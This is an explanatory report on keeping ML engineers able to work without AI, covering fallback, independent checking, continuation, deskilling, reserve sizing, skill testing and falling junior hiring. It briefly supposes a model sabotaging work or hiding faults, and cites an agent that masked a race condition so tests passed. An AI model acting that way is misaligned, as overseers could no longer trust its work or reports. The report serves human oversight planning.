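# Keeping machine-learning engineers and researchers able to work without AI: proposals, costs and funders

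## Why anyone would keep people who can do ML work without AI

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is used to build chatbots, image generators and coding agents. The engineers and researchers who build such systems now hand much of their own work to AI, so fewer of them practise building and debugging by hand. Unaided ability is what a person can do on an ML task without any generative AI, including agents, chatbots and code completion. A reserve is a group of people whom a company or country deliberately keeps able to work without AI. Keeping a reserve lowers output because its members would usually get more done with AI, so anyone who proposes one needs to explain what it is for.

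### What ML engineers and researchers do

An ML model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model does better on some measure. Someone has to write the code that does this, spread the job over many chips (thousands for a large model), and keep the chips synchronized, because one faulty chip or bad setting can stop the whole run.

A training run can also finish with no error message and still produce a worse model than it should have. An engineer then has to trace a slightly odd training curve to a cause in the data, the code or the hardware. Results need checking too, because a new method that beats an old one by two points may have done so because it is better, by chance, or because of a mistake in the test.

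In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide machine-learning work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea). They write that people usually start by carrying out tasks somebody else has specified, then move on to finding ways to reach a given goal, and at the most senior level decide which problems deserve the effort. AI has taken over this work starting with the most junior tasks.

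### How much of the work AI now does

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which includes a year when output had already begun to climb.) Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

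The company also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. It asked how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without AI, on projects they would have taken on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

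Google's share of new code that AI generates and people then review has also risen, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that humans remained involved even as AI took over some components. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*.

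Anthropic's 80% and Google DeepMind's 88% measure different things, and one company could truthfully report both. Anthropic counted who wrote the lines of code, while Google DeepMind counted the changes in which a person played some part. An engineer who describes a change in one sentence, reads the result and asks for a correction has steered it without typing any code. So the 88% is not evidence that the people involved could have written the changes by hand. One Anthropic employee quoted in the essay had written no code for about five months.

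People disagree about how much all this speeds up AI development. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a late-November interview that is in some tension with the October report,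 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Whether AI makes a company faster as a whole is disputed, but this matters less for unaided ability, because people lose practice either way when AI does the coding and debugging.

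### Fallback, check and continuation

Engineers and researchers able to work without AI can take over when AI fails or someone withdraws it, check AI's work independently, or keep working if people stop trusting a model or agree to pause development. These purposes require different people, and a programme that fits one may be nearly useless for another.

One reason is to have a fallback. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, list when an engineer must step in and work unaided, which is when the AI's code is wrong or insecure, the request falls outside what the model has seen, or the assistant is unavailable. An outage, a supplier's decision or a government order could each make it unavailable.

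Their economic model of the choice a firm faces has three main quantities. A worker has a skill *s* between 0 and 1, the rate at which that worker completes tasks correctly alone. The AI has a capability α on the same scale, and it fails with probability π. If the firm leaves everything to the AI and calls on the worker only when the AI fails, average output is roughly

(1 − π)α + πs.

The worker's skill affects only the last term. Suppose the AI fails 1% of the time, and training would raise *s* from 0.3 to 0.6. Average output then rises by 0.3% of a full load of tasks, which would hardly pay for any training. The calculation changes if a failure does damage far beyond the lost output, or if the downtime comes in one long stretch rather than scattered minutes. A company that wants a human fallback should therefore be able to say what kind of failure it is preparing for. For an ordinary outage,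 a contract with a second AI supplier is probably a better purchase.

Anthropic's essay describes a case that shows what such a fallback would have to do. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster, the linked machines on which the jobs ran. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work normally takes two to three days. If those are eight-hour days, an engineer without AI would take eight to twelve times as long, assuming the engineer is in good practice. Someone who knows this particular cluster and can start at once would be a much better fallback than a brilliant researcher who has never worked on it.

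Someone who checks AI's work must be able to judge independently whether code or a result is right, and must have the time to do so. Speed and knowledge of one company's machines matter little. Two human researchers at Anthropic spent about a week on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while Claude agents closed 97%. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a limitation that someone checking the 97% figure would need to know to ask about.

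Anthropic already has AI do some of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. Very good engineers wrote that code, which is a reason not to assume that people check better. But a model that reviews work by a model of the same family may share its blind spots, and if the worry is that the models themselves are untrustworthy, their agreement with each other offers little reassurance.

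Another Anthropic test gives some idea of what experienced people add. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had led a working session astray and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both sets, which is a reason for some caution about the numbers.

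Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee an effective check. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, especially where the AI is stronger. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer and looks for reasons to object is likely to miss things. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Reviewers in a hurry are unlikely to work a problem through for themselves. People who serve as a check need protected time, and they need not work for the company whose models they examine. They are part of what could be called oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools available for understanding and controlling AI development.

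Continuation is the most demanding case. An outage leaves the existing software as it was, but a company with good reason to think that its main model has been sabotaging work or hiding faults would also have reason to distrust the code the model wrote, the tests it ran and the tools it built. At Anthropic, that would include more than four-fifths of recently merged code. The people who take over would need to cover everything from data and training code to chips and evaluation for months, and one missing speciality can hold up the rest. If the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's poll is anywhere near right, keeping up the old pace would also take several times the staff, which nobody is likely to pay for. A realistic plan for continuation would have a modest team run something smaller and simpler than what the company runs today.

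A possible pause in frontier AI development is only a limited reason to keep people who can do ML work without AI. Anthropic believes the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) can keep up, and it expects it would join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But existing models would still be available after work on new ones stopped. People would have to work unaided only if the terms of the pause also barred using AI for research, or if distrust of the current models was the reason for pausing. The need for inspectors who can recognize a training run is more certain because, as Anthropic points out, a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

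### Deskilling, never-skilling and the ironies of automation

All of this matters more because abilities take effort to keep. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and never-skilling is the failure to acquire one because AI did the work that would have taught it. Researchers have reported weaker unaided performance after AI use among programmers, school pupils and doctors.

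A training programme can refresh the skills of a senior engineer who has gone rusty, but a junior who never learned to trace a failed run has no such skill to refresh. That gap may stay hidden for years, until the seniors leave. A fall in junior hiring widens it, and so does the loss of informal help. One Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to do each other small favours, such as helping to get a script to run, and that Claude now does these faster. The employee regretted the lost contact, but these favours were often also training, though no budget listed them as such, and juniors now get less of it.

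The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about skill and automation in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). In Singh and colleagues' summary, she argued that more reliable systems leave operators less able to intervene when failures occur. People keep a skill by using it, and a reliable system takes away occasions to use it, starting with the easy ones. The human is left with the rare cases the machine could not handle, which are likely to be hard and which arrive when the human is least prepared.

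Engineers' opportunities to practise can disappear quickly. Anthropic reports that on the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The share of sessions that did not clearly succeed, and so might have given an engineer some practice, therefore fell from about three in four to about one in four. Claude judged these sessions too, and the mix of tasks may have shifted. Another employee described days when everything breaks for no reason they can see: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

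Bainbridge's point about lost practice applies well to ML, but her point about time pressure is weaker there. An operator in a plant or a cockpit may have only minutes to act, whereas a crashed training run can usually wait, though the delay costs money.

A fair objection is that a company should let the skill go if failures become rare and cheap enough. Singh and colleagues accept this for the fallback, because greater reliability makes it less likely that anyone will need one. They add that workers learn best beside a system that mostly works but sometimes fails, so a firm's reason to keep people involved can be strongest at middling reliability. The objection has much less force against continuation, because a model can be extremely reliable in daily work and still give people grounds to distrust it.

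### Five proposals, mostly borrowed

Five kinds of measure might keep a reserve in being:

- Companies could protect junior posts, through a junior quota (a rule or pledge that a set share of posts goes to people early in their careers) or through preceptorships, in which a trained senior engineer teaches and assesses a few juniors on a real product team for a year or more.
- Employers and universities could set training periods in which people do the work without AI before they delegate it.
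- Teams could hold AI-off drills, planned exercises in which they run, repair or rebuild a system with the AI tools switched off.
- Infrastructure engineers could write down how their systems work and fail, including as much as they can of their tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not put on paper.
- Governments could pay for academic compute, meaning time on powerful chips for university researchers, and for doctorates, so that people learn ML research outside the companies.

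Very few of these measures were first proposed for ML. The main exception is public money for academic compute, which usually aims to widen access to research, not to preserve unaided ability. The rest come from software engineering in general, or from aviation, medicine and vocational training. The measures that Singh and colleagues list as already in use aren't specific to ML either. They are AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases a person must handle before getting access to AI, staged access, and rules that require people to commit to a judgement before consulting the system. The only employer they name is Shell, an energy company, which requires early-career staff to frame a problem before turning to AI.

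Borrowing the practice from other fields is reasonable, but the loss of output may differ in ML. If a researcher produces four times as much with AI, spending one day of a five-day week without it cuts weekly output by 15%. If AI only doubles output, the loss is 10%. The value of the practice is harder to estimate because ML methods and tools can change within a year or two, so a company may pay to preserve an ability that nobody would need in an emergency.

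## Choosing which abilities to keep, in how many people, and how to test them

A skill can become obsolete when tools change or when AI outdoes every human expert. The strongest objection to building a reserve is that it may be useless if AI reaches that level soon. Someone who starts a four-year training post in 2027 will qualify in 2031, and some forecasts expect AI to overtake the best human ML researchers well before then.

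### Will AI make a reserve pointless?

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

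Their main evidence is METR's October estimate for Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a chance below 4% of such a speed-up by November 2026. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with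 a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 2047.

These forecasts concern different milestones. AI could outperform every ML researcher years before it outperforms the best lawyers and accountants at an acceptable price, and the first milestone is the one that matters for a reserve. The panel also answered months before METR published its estimate.

Both groups have made forecasting errors, so neither record settles the matter. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model did so shortly after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading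 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Daniel Kokotajlo's date for full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the sharp revision came in November.

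A reserve is partly insurance against such forecasts being wrong. A company can shut one down in a few months, but would need years to rebuild it once the last people with the skill had left. A 50% chance that AI will make the reserve useless halves its expected benefit. That may still be enough to justify a small reserve, but a large one becomes much harder to defend.

Another reply is that checking work may take less skill than producing it. To hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster on AI chips, Anthropic uses a test on a simulated chip. Hume reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that Claude Opus 4.5 took 11.5 hours to get one program down to 1,487 clock cycles. Anyone can check that result by running the simulator and reading the cycle count, though few people could write the program.

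Hume also describes a case where checking took expertise. In an earlier attempt, Claude stopped because it had concluded that the chip's memory speed ruled out further gains. Hume knew that better solutions existed and told Claude what count was achievable, and Claude then found the trick. Most people who take the test reach the same wrong conclusion, so an unpractised reviewer would probably have accepted Claude's. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that people may find automated research harder to understand, and that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. The reply is therefore convincing where an independent measurement exists, but weaker where a reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

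Some purposes need only a few people. The think tank IFP proposes a staff of 184 and a budget of $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The Center would post some of its staff inside AI companies. A few dozen staff who can work without AI could examine a company's claims without depending on the company's own models, and the rest would not need that ability.

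If the November forecast is right, a human fallback for outages would be worth very little, because people could replace only a tiny part of the lost output. Independent checking would still be useful as long as people could follow the work, and so would inspectors who can recognize a training run. Having a small team able to continue the work would also still be useful, because greater capability does not make a model more trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues themselves write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and they call for a pause.

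If that forecast is right, though, no new trainee would be ready in time. Keeping today's experienced engineers in practice would be the sensible measure, and it is also the quickest to start.

### Which abilities to keep

Most ML abilities can be sorted by whether anyone would need them in an emergency and how long a good engineer would take to regain them.

The ability to diagnose a diverging run is worth keeping for both reasons. A run diverges when its loss, the measure of error that training should reduce, rises and does not recover. To find the cause, an engineer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and changes one thing at a time. If the trouble returns at the same batch of data, the data is probably the cause. If it disappears on different machines, a chip may be faulty, and if smaller training steps fix it, the original steps were probably too large. Chan and colleagues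 note that monitoring large runs involves rules of thumb and interventions made on the fly. People learn these mostly from runs that fail, and it is expensive to make large runs fail for practice.

Writing a basic distributed training loop (a program that trains one model on several chips) is worth keeping for what it teaches. No company would run its main model on a loop that somebody wrote in a day, but a person who has written one understands what the complicated version does. In the simplest design, each of *N* chips holds a copy of the model's numbers, *w*. From its own share of the data, chip *i* calculates a gradient *gᵢ*, which shows how the error changes as those numbers change. The chips average their gradients and all make the same update:

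w ← w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here η sets the step size. If a programmer adds the gradients and forgets to divide by *N*, each step on 64 chips is 64 times too large. The run may then diverge without any error message. Someone who has made this mistake while coding by hand is more likely to think of it when a real run fails. Engineers could also continue the work from a simple loop if nobody trusted the existing code.

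Reading training code matters most for checking, particularly at companies where AI wrote most of it. The reader has to notice what is missing, such as that division, as well as what is wrong. Reading probably takes less practice to maintain than writing, but people may need to write a lot of code before they can read it critically.

Anyone judging an evaluation that compares two systems has to ask whether test questions leaked into the training data, whether both systems had the same tools, and whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would explain. Suppose two models each answer about 70% of 500 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 2.9 percentage points, so a two-point lead is little evidence that one model is better. The arithmetic is easy to relearn, but the habit of asking for it is harder to relearn,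 and any independent check depends on that habit.

Engineers in the reserve don't need to stay practised in exact syntax or boilerplate, the routine code for reading settings or drawing charts. Both change often, and a good engineer with a manual can relearn them in days. The reserve therefore needs offline copies of the manuals.

Making code run as fast as possible on a chip is a borderline candidate for protected practice. By January 2026 Claude matched the best human result on Hume's two-hour test, and slower code can still train a model, though it costs more. A continuation team running something small could probably afford that. Tough debugging, systems design and working out how to verify that systems are correct are better candidates, and Hume writes that performance engineers now spend their time on these.

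### Grades of "without AI"

A programme has to say which tools people give up. Four grades cover most cases:

1. **No agent.** People may question a chatbot and accept code suggestions, but no AI edits files or runs commands by itself.
2. **No AI-written code.** A chatbot may explain an error or an idea, but people write every line.
3. **No generative AI.** People still have manuals, debuggers and ordinary search. Unaided ability means ability at this grade.
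4. **No AI tool at all.** AI-based monitoring, code review and search go too. In the strictest version, so does any software that AI wrote.

The right grade depends on the emergency. If a supplier withdraws its coding agent but a small model still runs on the company's own machines, the first or second grade is realistic. If the company no longer trusts the models, the fourth is more appropriate, but it is much harder to arrange. Anthropic, for example, might have to go back to a copy of its code from early 2025, before Claude wrote much of it. The third grade is a reasonable standard for most training and testing because it is strict enough to show what people can do without requiring the company to rebuild its working environment.

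Organisers will find it easier to enforce a list of permitted tools than a list of banned ones, because software suppliers keep adding AI to existing products. A search engine that puts an AI-written answer above its results breaks the rules of the third grade even if the user didn't ask for that answer.

### How many people a reserve needs

The size of the group should depend on its purpose. A group that checks one company's evaluations might need ten people, while a continuation team might need 50 to cover every speciality even if one person resigns.

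This example uses illustrative numbers for a reserve of 200 people, perhaps four such teams. If members stay eight years on average, 25 leave each year (200 / 8), and 25 newly qualified people must replace them. If half of all trainees drop out before they qualify, the programme must hire 50 a year.

Training takes four years, and trainees drop out evenly over that time. Each intake therefore shrinks steadily from 50 to 25 and averages 37.5. With four intakes in training at once, there are about 4 × 37.5 = 150 trainees at any time, in addition to the 200 qualified members. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

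| Assumption | Newly qualified a year | Hires a year | Trainees at any time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 25 | 50 | 150 |
| Members stay four years instead of eight | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| A quarter drop out instead of half | 25 | 33 | 117 |
| Training takes two years instead of four | 25 | 50 | 75 |

If members leave twice as fast, the programme needs twice as many trainees, all of whom must be paid and taught. Each departure is a loss to the company that trained the member but a much smaller one to the country, because many of those who leave will take some unaided ability to another employer.

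Starting with no members, this programme would produce its first 25 after four years and reach 200 after about 12. A planner who gives any weight to the faster forecasts would have to fill the first reserve with people who already have the skill and use the trainees to replace them as they leave.

### How to test unaided ability

Work that people do with AI shows little about what they could do alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which junior patent lawyers with AI matched senior lawyers. On a later task without AI, the juniors did no better on average than a control group. Yao also cites hiring and investment experiments in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4 to 9% less accurate.

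Yao's own study is about whether tests that forbid AI can distinguish people who practise with AI's help from people who let it do the practice for them. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice puzzles and enter rated contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing effectively stops them from using AI there. Yao linked 2,480 of these users to the finalists of two contests that do keep AI out, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

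There is no record of who used AI, so Yao inferred it from three signs: solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts per solved problem, and retrying less often within half an hour of a failure. These signs grew stronger among people who entered after GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, came out in June 2021. The share of problems they solved at the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points relative to people who entered before 2019. But neither group's behaviour changed suddenly when ChatGPT appeared, and the gap between the groups was largest on problems that AI handled badly, so something other than AI may explain part of the change.

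Among users with no link to either contest, those whose habits looked more AI-like improved less. Users one standard deviation higher on this pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points, against an average gain of about 300. Yao found no clear association among the finalists. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it almost disappears under the worst-case assumption about who stopped practising.

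The association was the opposite at the ICPC finals. Among contestants who had entered in the AI era, a shift towards AI-like practice that was one standard deviation larger was associated with solving about 0.16 more problems, relative to the pattern among pre-AI entrants. Teams with AI-era members solved 4.8 problems on average. The estimate is based on 67 AI-era contestants, and its p-value rises from 0.028 to 0.18 under a more conservative calculation.

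Yao infers that the qualifying rounds had already removed those who let AI do the practice for them. If so, the finalists who used AI were mostly people who had kept making an effort themselves. This explanation fits both results, but the evidence is thin.

The practical suggestion is to allow AI in training, preferably for hints rather than solutions, and to test people without it along the way. According to Yao, an MIT committee similarly suggested in August 2026 that courses could allow unlimited AI on assignments if the main assessment forbids it.

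A reserve needs training as well as tests because, as Yao writes, "what a gate restores is the signal, not the skill." A company that tests 500 engineers and picks the best 50 has found skilled people but trained nobody. If most of those 50 learned their trade before AI agents, the next search will find fewer. A test may encourage people to practise for it, but Yao's data cannot show whether that happened.

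The ICPC and IOI programming contests are a better model for the conditions of an ML test than for its content. Their rules don't mention AI, but they exclude it by barring personal devices, cutting contestants off from outside help and supervising them. However, the contest puzzles have clear right answers, whereas an ML fault may take days to find and may have several plausible causes.

At Anthropic, Hume twice had to redesign a realistic hiring test that permitted AI because new Claude models did too well on it. About 1,000 candidates took the original, which gave them four hours to debug and speed up a program. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume made the test harder and cut the time to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score. The third version uses odd puzzles that look much less like the job.

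Some colleagues had suggested banning AI from the test. Hume was reluctant, partly because a ban is hard to enforce on a take-home test, and partly because the engineers would have AI at work. A reserve needs to know what its people can do without AI, so the second reason doesn't apply, and testing them in a supervised room makes a ban easier to enforce. Realistic tests then become useful again, even ones that a model can finish in an hour.

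A test for a reserve might give people a small cluster, an evaluation with leaked questions and a few training programs, some with planted faults. The other programs should be sound, so that people who object to everything don't score well. A written quiz, like the one Shen and Tamkin gave developers who had just learned a new programming library, is a cheap supplement, but it cannot show whether someone can fix a failed run.

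Scores for individuals will be rough. Someone who finds 60% of planted faults in the long run will find eight or more out of ten about one time in six. A programme should therefore be slow to dismiss anyone over a single result. It should also use new faults each year so that members don't learn the answers.

### What current metrics would miss

Even a company with no reserve could monitor whether its staff are losing these abilities. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and development, and several of them relate to human expertise.

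The closest thing to a test of unaided ability is a comparison of people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same research tasks. The scores of people working alone would show what humans can still do, and the gap between the mixed teams and AI alone would show whether human involvement still helps. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately feasible. Skilled participants are expensive, and some developers now decline to work without AI. Results are also hard to compare over time, because a lower human score might only mean that the participants were weaker that year. The comparison provides little evidence about oversight if the people and the AI divide up the tasks and never check each other's work.

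Another metric counts researchers by team and seniority and estimates how much their performance varies. Personnel departments already hold most of the data on numbers and pay. Fewer researchers could mean less oversight capacity, but Chan and colleagues point out that headcount also depends on funding and may rise until automation is nearly complete. The performance measures they suggest include salaries, code commits and computing budgets. All of these reflect what people achieve with AI, so a team could look stronger every year while its members' unaided ability fell.

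Time-tracking software could give an earlier warning than tests. Chan and colleagues would use it to record how long researchers spend writing and debugging code, and how long they spend directing AI or reviewing its output. A fall in hands-on hours would show that researchers are getting less practice, but not how well they work. Another metric, the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects under each level of human review, would show whether reviewers still catch mistakes.

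None of the 14 retests the same people without AI over time, which a company would need to do to detect deskilling. It could do so fairly cheaply by running only the human-only part of the comparison and giving a fixed group of staff new tasks of equal difficulty every year. To detect never-skilling, it would compare each year's recruits with earlier ones after the same time in the job, say two years. Testing should start soon, because a company that waits until its engineers seem rusty will have no earlier scores for comparison.

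## Keeping junior posts open

The example reserve of 200 people needs 50 new trainees a year, which is possible only if companies keep offering posts where beginners can learn the work. Companies now offer fewer such posts in software, and probably in ML too. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

### How far junior hiring has fallen

The newest US figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Among people aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three rose about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore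 about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

(Many articles quote 13% instead. That figure comes from an earlier version of the same study and a different method. On the current measure, the July 2025 data give 15%.)

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. A rule that applies only to layoffs would therefore miss most of what has happened.

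Job advertisements also support this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and the nonprofit Girls Who Code. Between early 2022 and early 2026, the share of software-developer postings asking for two years' experience or less fell from 19.3% to 14.1%, while the share asking for ten years or more rose from 10.7% to 15.9%. Total employment of developers has kept growing since 2023, so employers still want developers, but they increasingly want experienced ones.

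The evidence on ML itself is thinner, and most of it comes from one company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that juniors make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. The share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's ML managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to a summary of the study by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (*Anthropic发布内部就业报告*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave as a reason that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

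These percentages can mislead, because Anthropic tripled in size over roughly the same period. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors among them doubled (3 × 14 / 21 = 2). The number of juniors it hires each year has fallen only if its total technical hiring grew less than threefold. So Anthropic may be training as many beginners as it did in early 2025, although its junior job postings have dropped sharply since December of that year. Anthropic also sells the product it credits with the change. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned its motives for publishing shortly before a possible stock-market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

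### AI, interest rates or the end of a boom

Technology companies hired heavily while interest rates were low, then cut back when rates rose. According to Dataconomy, the venture capital firm SignalFire considers this a major reason for the loss of junior posts, and found that leaner companies still wanted people for ML and data engineering.

The timing partly supports SignalFire. In the Burning Glass data, postings for ten-year veterans had overtaken those for beginners by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared and two years before Claude Code. AI can hardly have changed hiring that fast. Comparisons that start in early 2022 also make the fall look larger, because software postings on the job site Indeed peaked then, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among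 recent computing graduates at around 7.1% and attribute part of it to the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little evidence that interest rates explain the fall in junior employment. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 after adjusting for each occupation's exposure to interest rates. The gap also persisted when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs, where over-hiring should matter most.

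Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points. With controls for interest rates, education and remote work together, the gap is 8.0 points with a standard error of 5.7, so it is compatible with no effect. Because exposed jobs are often graduate jobs, the gap may partly reflect something else that hit young graduates, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The three economists call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

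More recent hiring suggests that boom and bust alone doesn't explain the loss of junior posts. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that US software listings had risen 15% by October 2026, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers was down 20%. If companies had cut junior posts only because they were short of money, they should have brought juniors back when they started hiring again. Stan (2026), in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*, reports that researchers at Harvard and INSEAD also found entry-level hiring 15% lower at startups built around AI than at other startups. The two kinds of startup may differ in other ways, however.

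The end of the boom probably started the decline in junior posts, and AI has probably kept it going. If so, the posts won't come back just because interest rates fall. A company that wants a reserve can act without knowing what caused the decline, but a legislature considering a permanent quota has more reason to wait for better evidence.

### The preceptorship

The most developed proposal for junior posts comes from two Microsoft executives, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business, and Scott Hanselman, who runs its work with outside developers. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* (2026), they argue that coding agents make experienced engineers more productive but slow beginners down, because beginners can't yet tell good output from bad. A company that looks only at this year's output will therefore hire seniors and automate the juniors'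 work. Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to hire beginners anyway and accept that the new hires will at first reduce a team's capacity.

In one of their examples, a program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The agent inserted a short pause, which hid the fault without removing it. A beginner might have missed this and accepted the fix once the tests passed. An ML agent could similarly lower the step size of a training run that keeps diverging because of a corrupted batch of data. The loss would stop rising, but the corrupted batch would still be there.

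Under their proposal, a senior engineer, called a preceptor, would teach three to five juniors, depending on the difficulty of the software and the juniors' experience. They say traditional software teams commonly have about ten juniors to one lead. The programme would run for at least a year, and the organisation would make the juniors' learning an explicit goal. Preceptors would have to explain the reasoning behind decisions they normally make without comment.

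With juniors, the coding assistant would also ask questions and let them attempt an answer before it wrote any code, then explain the code, quiz them on the main decisions, and keep a record of their strengths and weaknesses. Preceptors could read the chat logs to see where a junior had gone wrong. Russinovich and Hanselman also assume an "effectively unlimited inference budget", meaning that juniors could use the AI as much as they liked. For ML, the proposal would also need a budget for training runs, including failed ones.

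The idea comes from a preceptor programme that Hanselman's wife went through in a hospital as a student nurse, according to LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026). Hospitals value such programmes partly because they help keep staff who are expensive to replace. Hanselman preferred this model to an internship because he wanted juniors to feel free to question their seniors. He and Russinovich admit that the model would slow delivery and could be hard to sell to investors.

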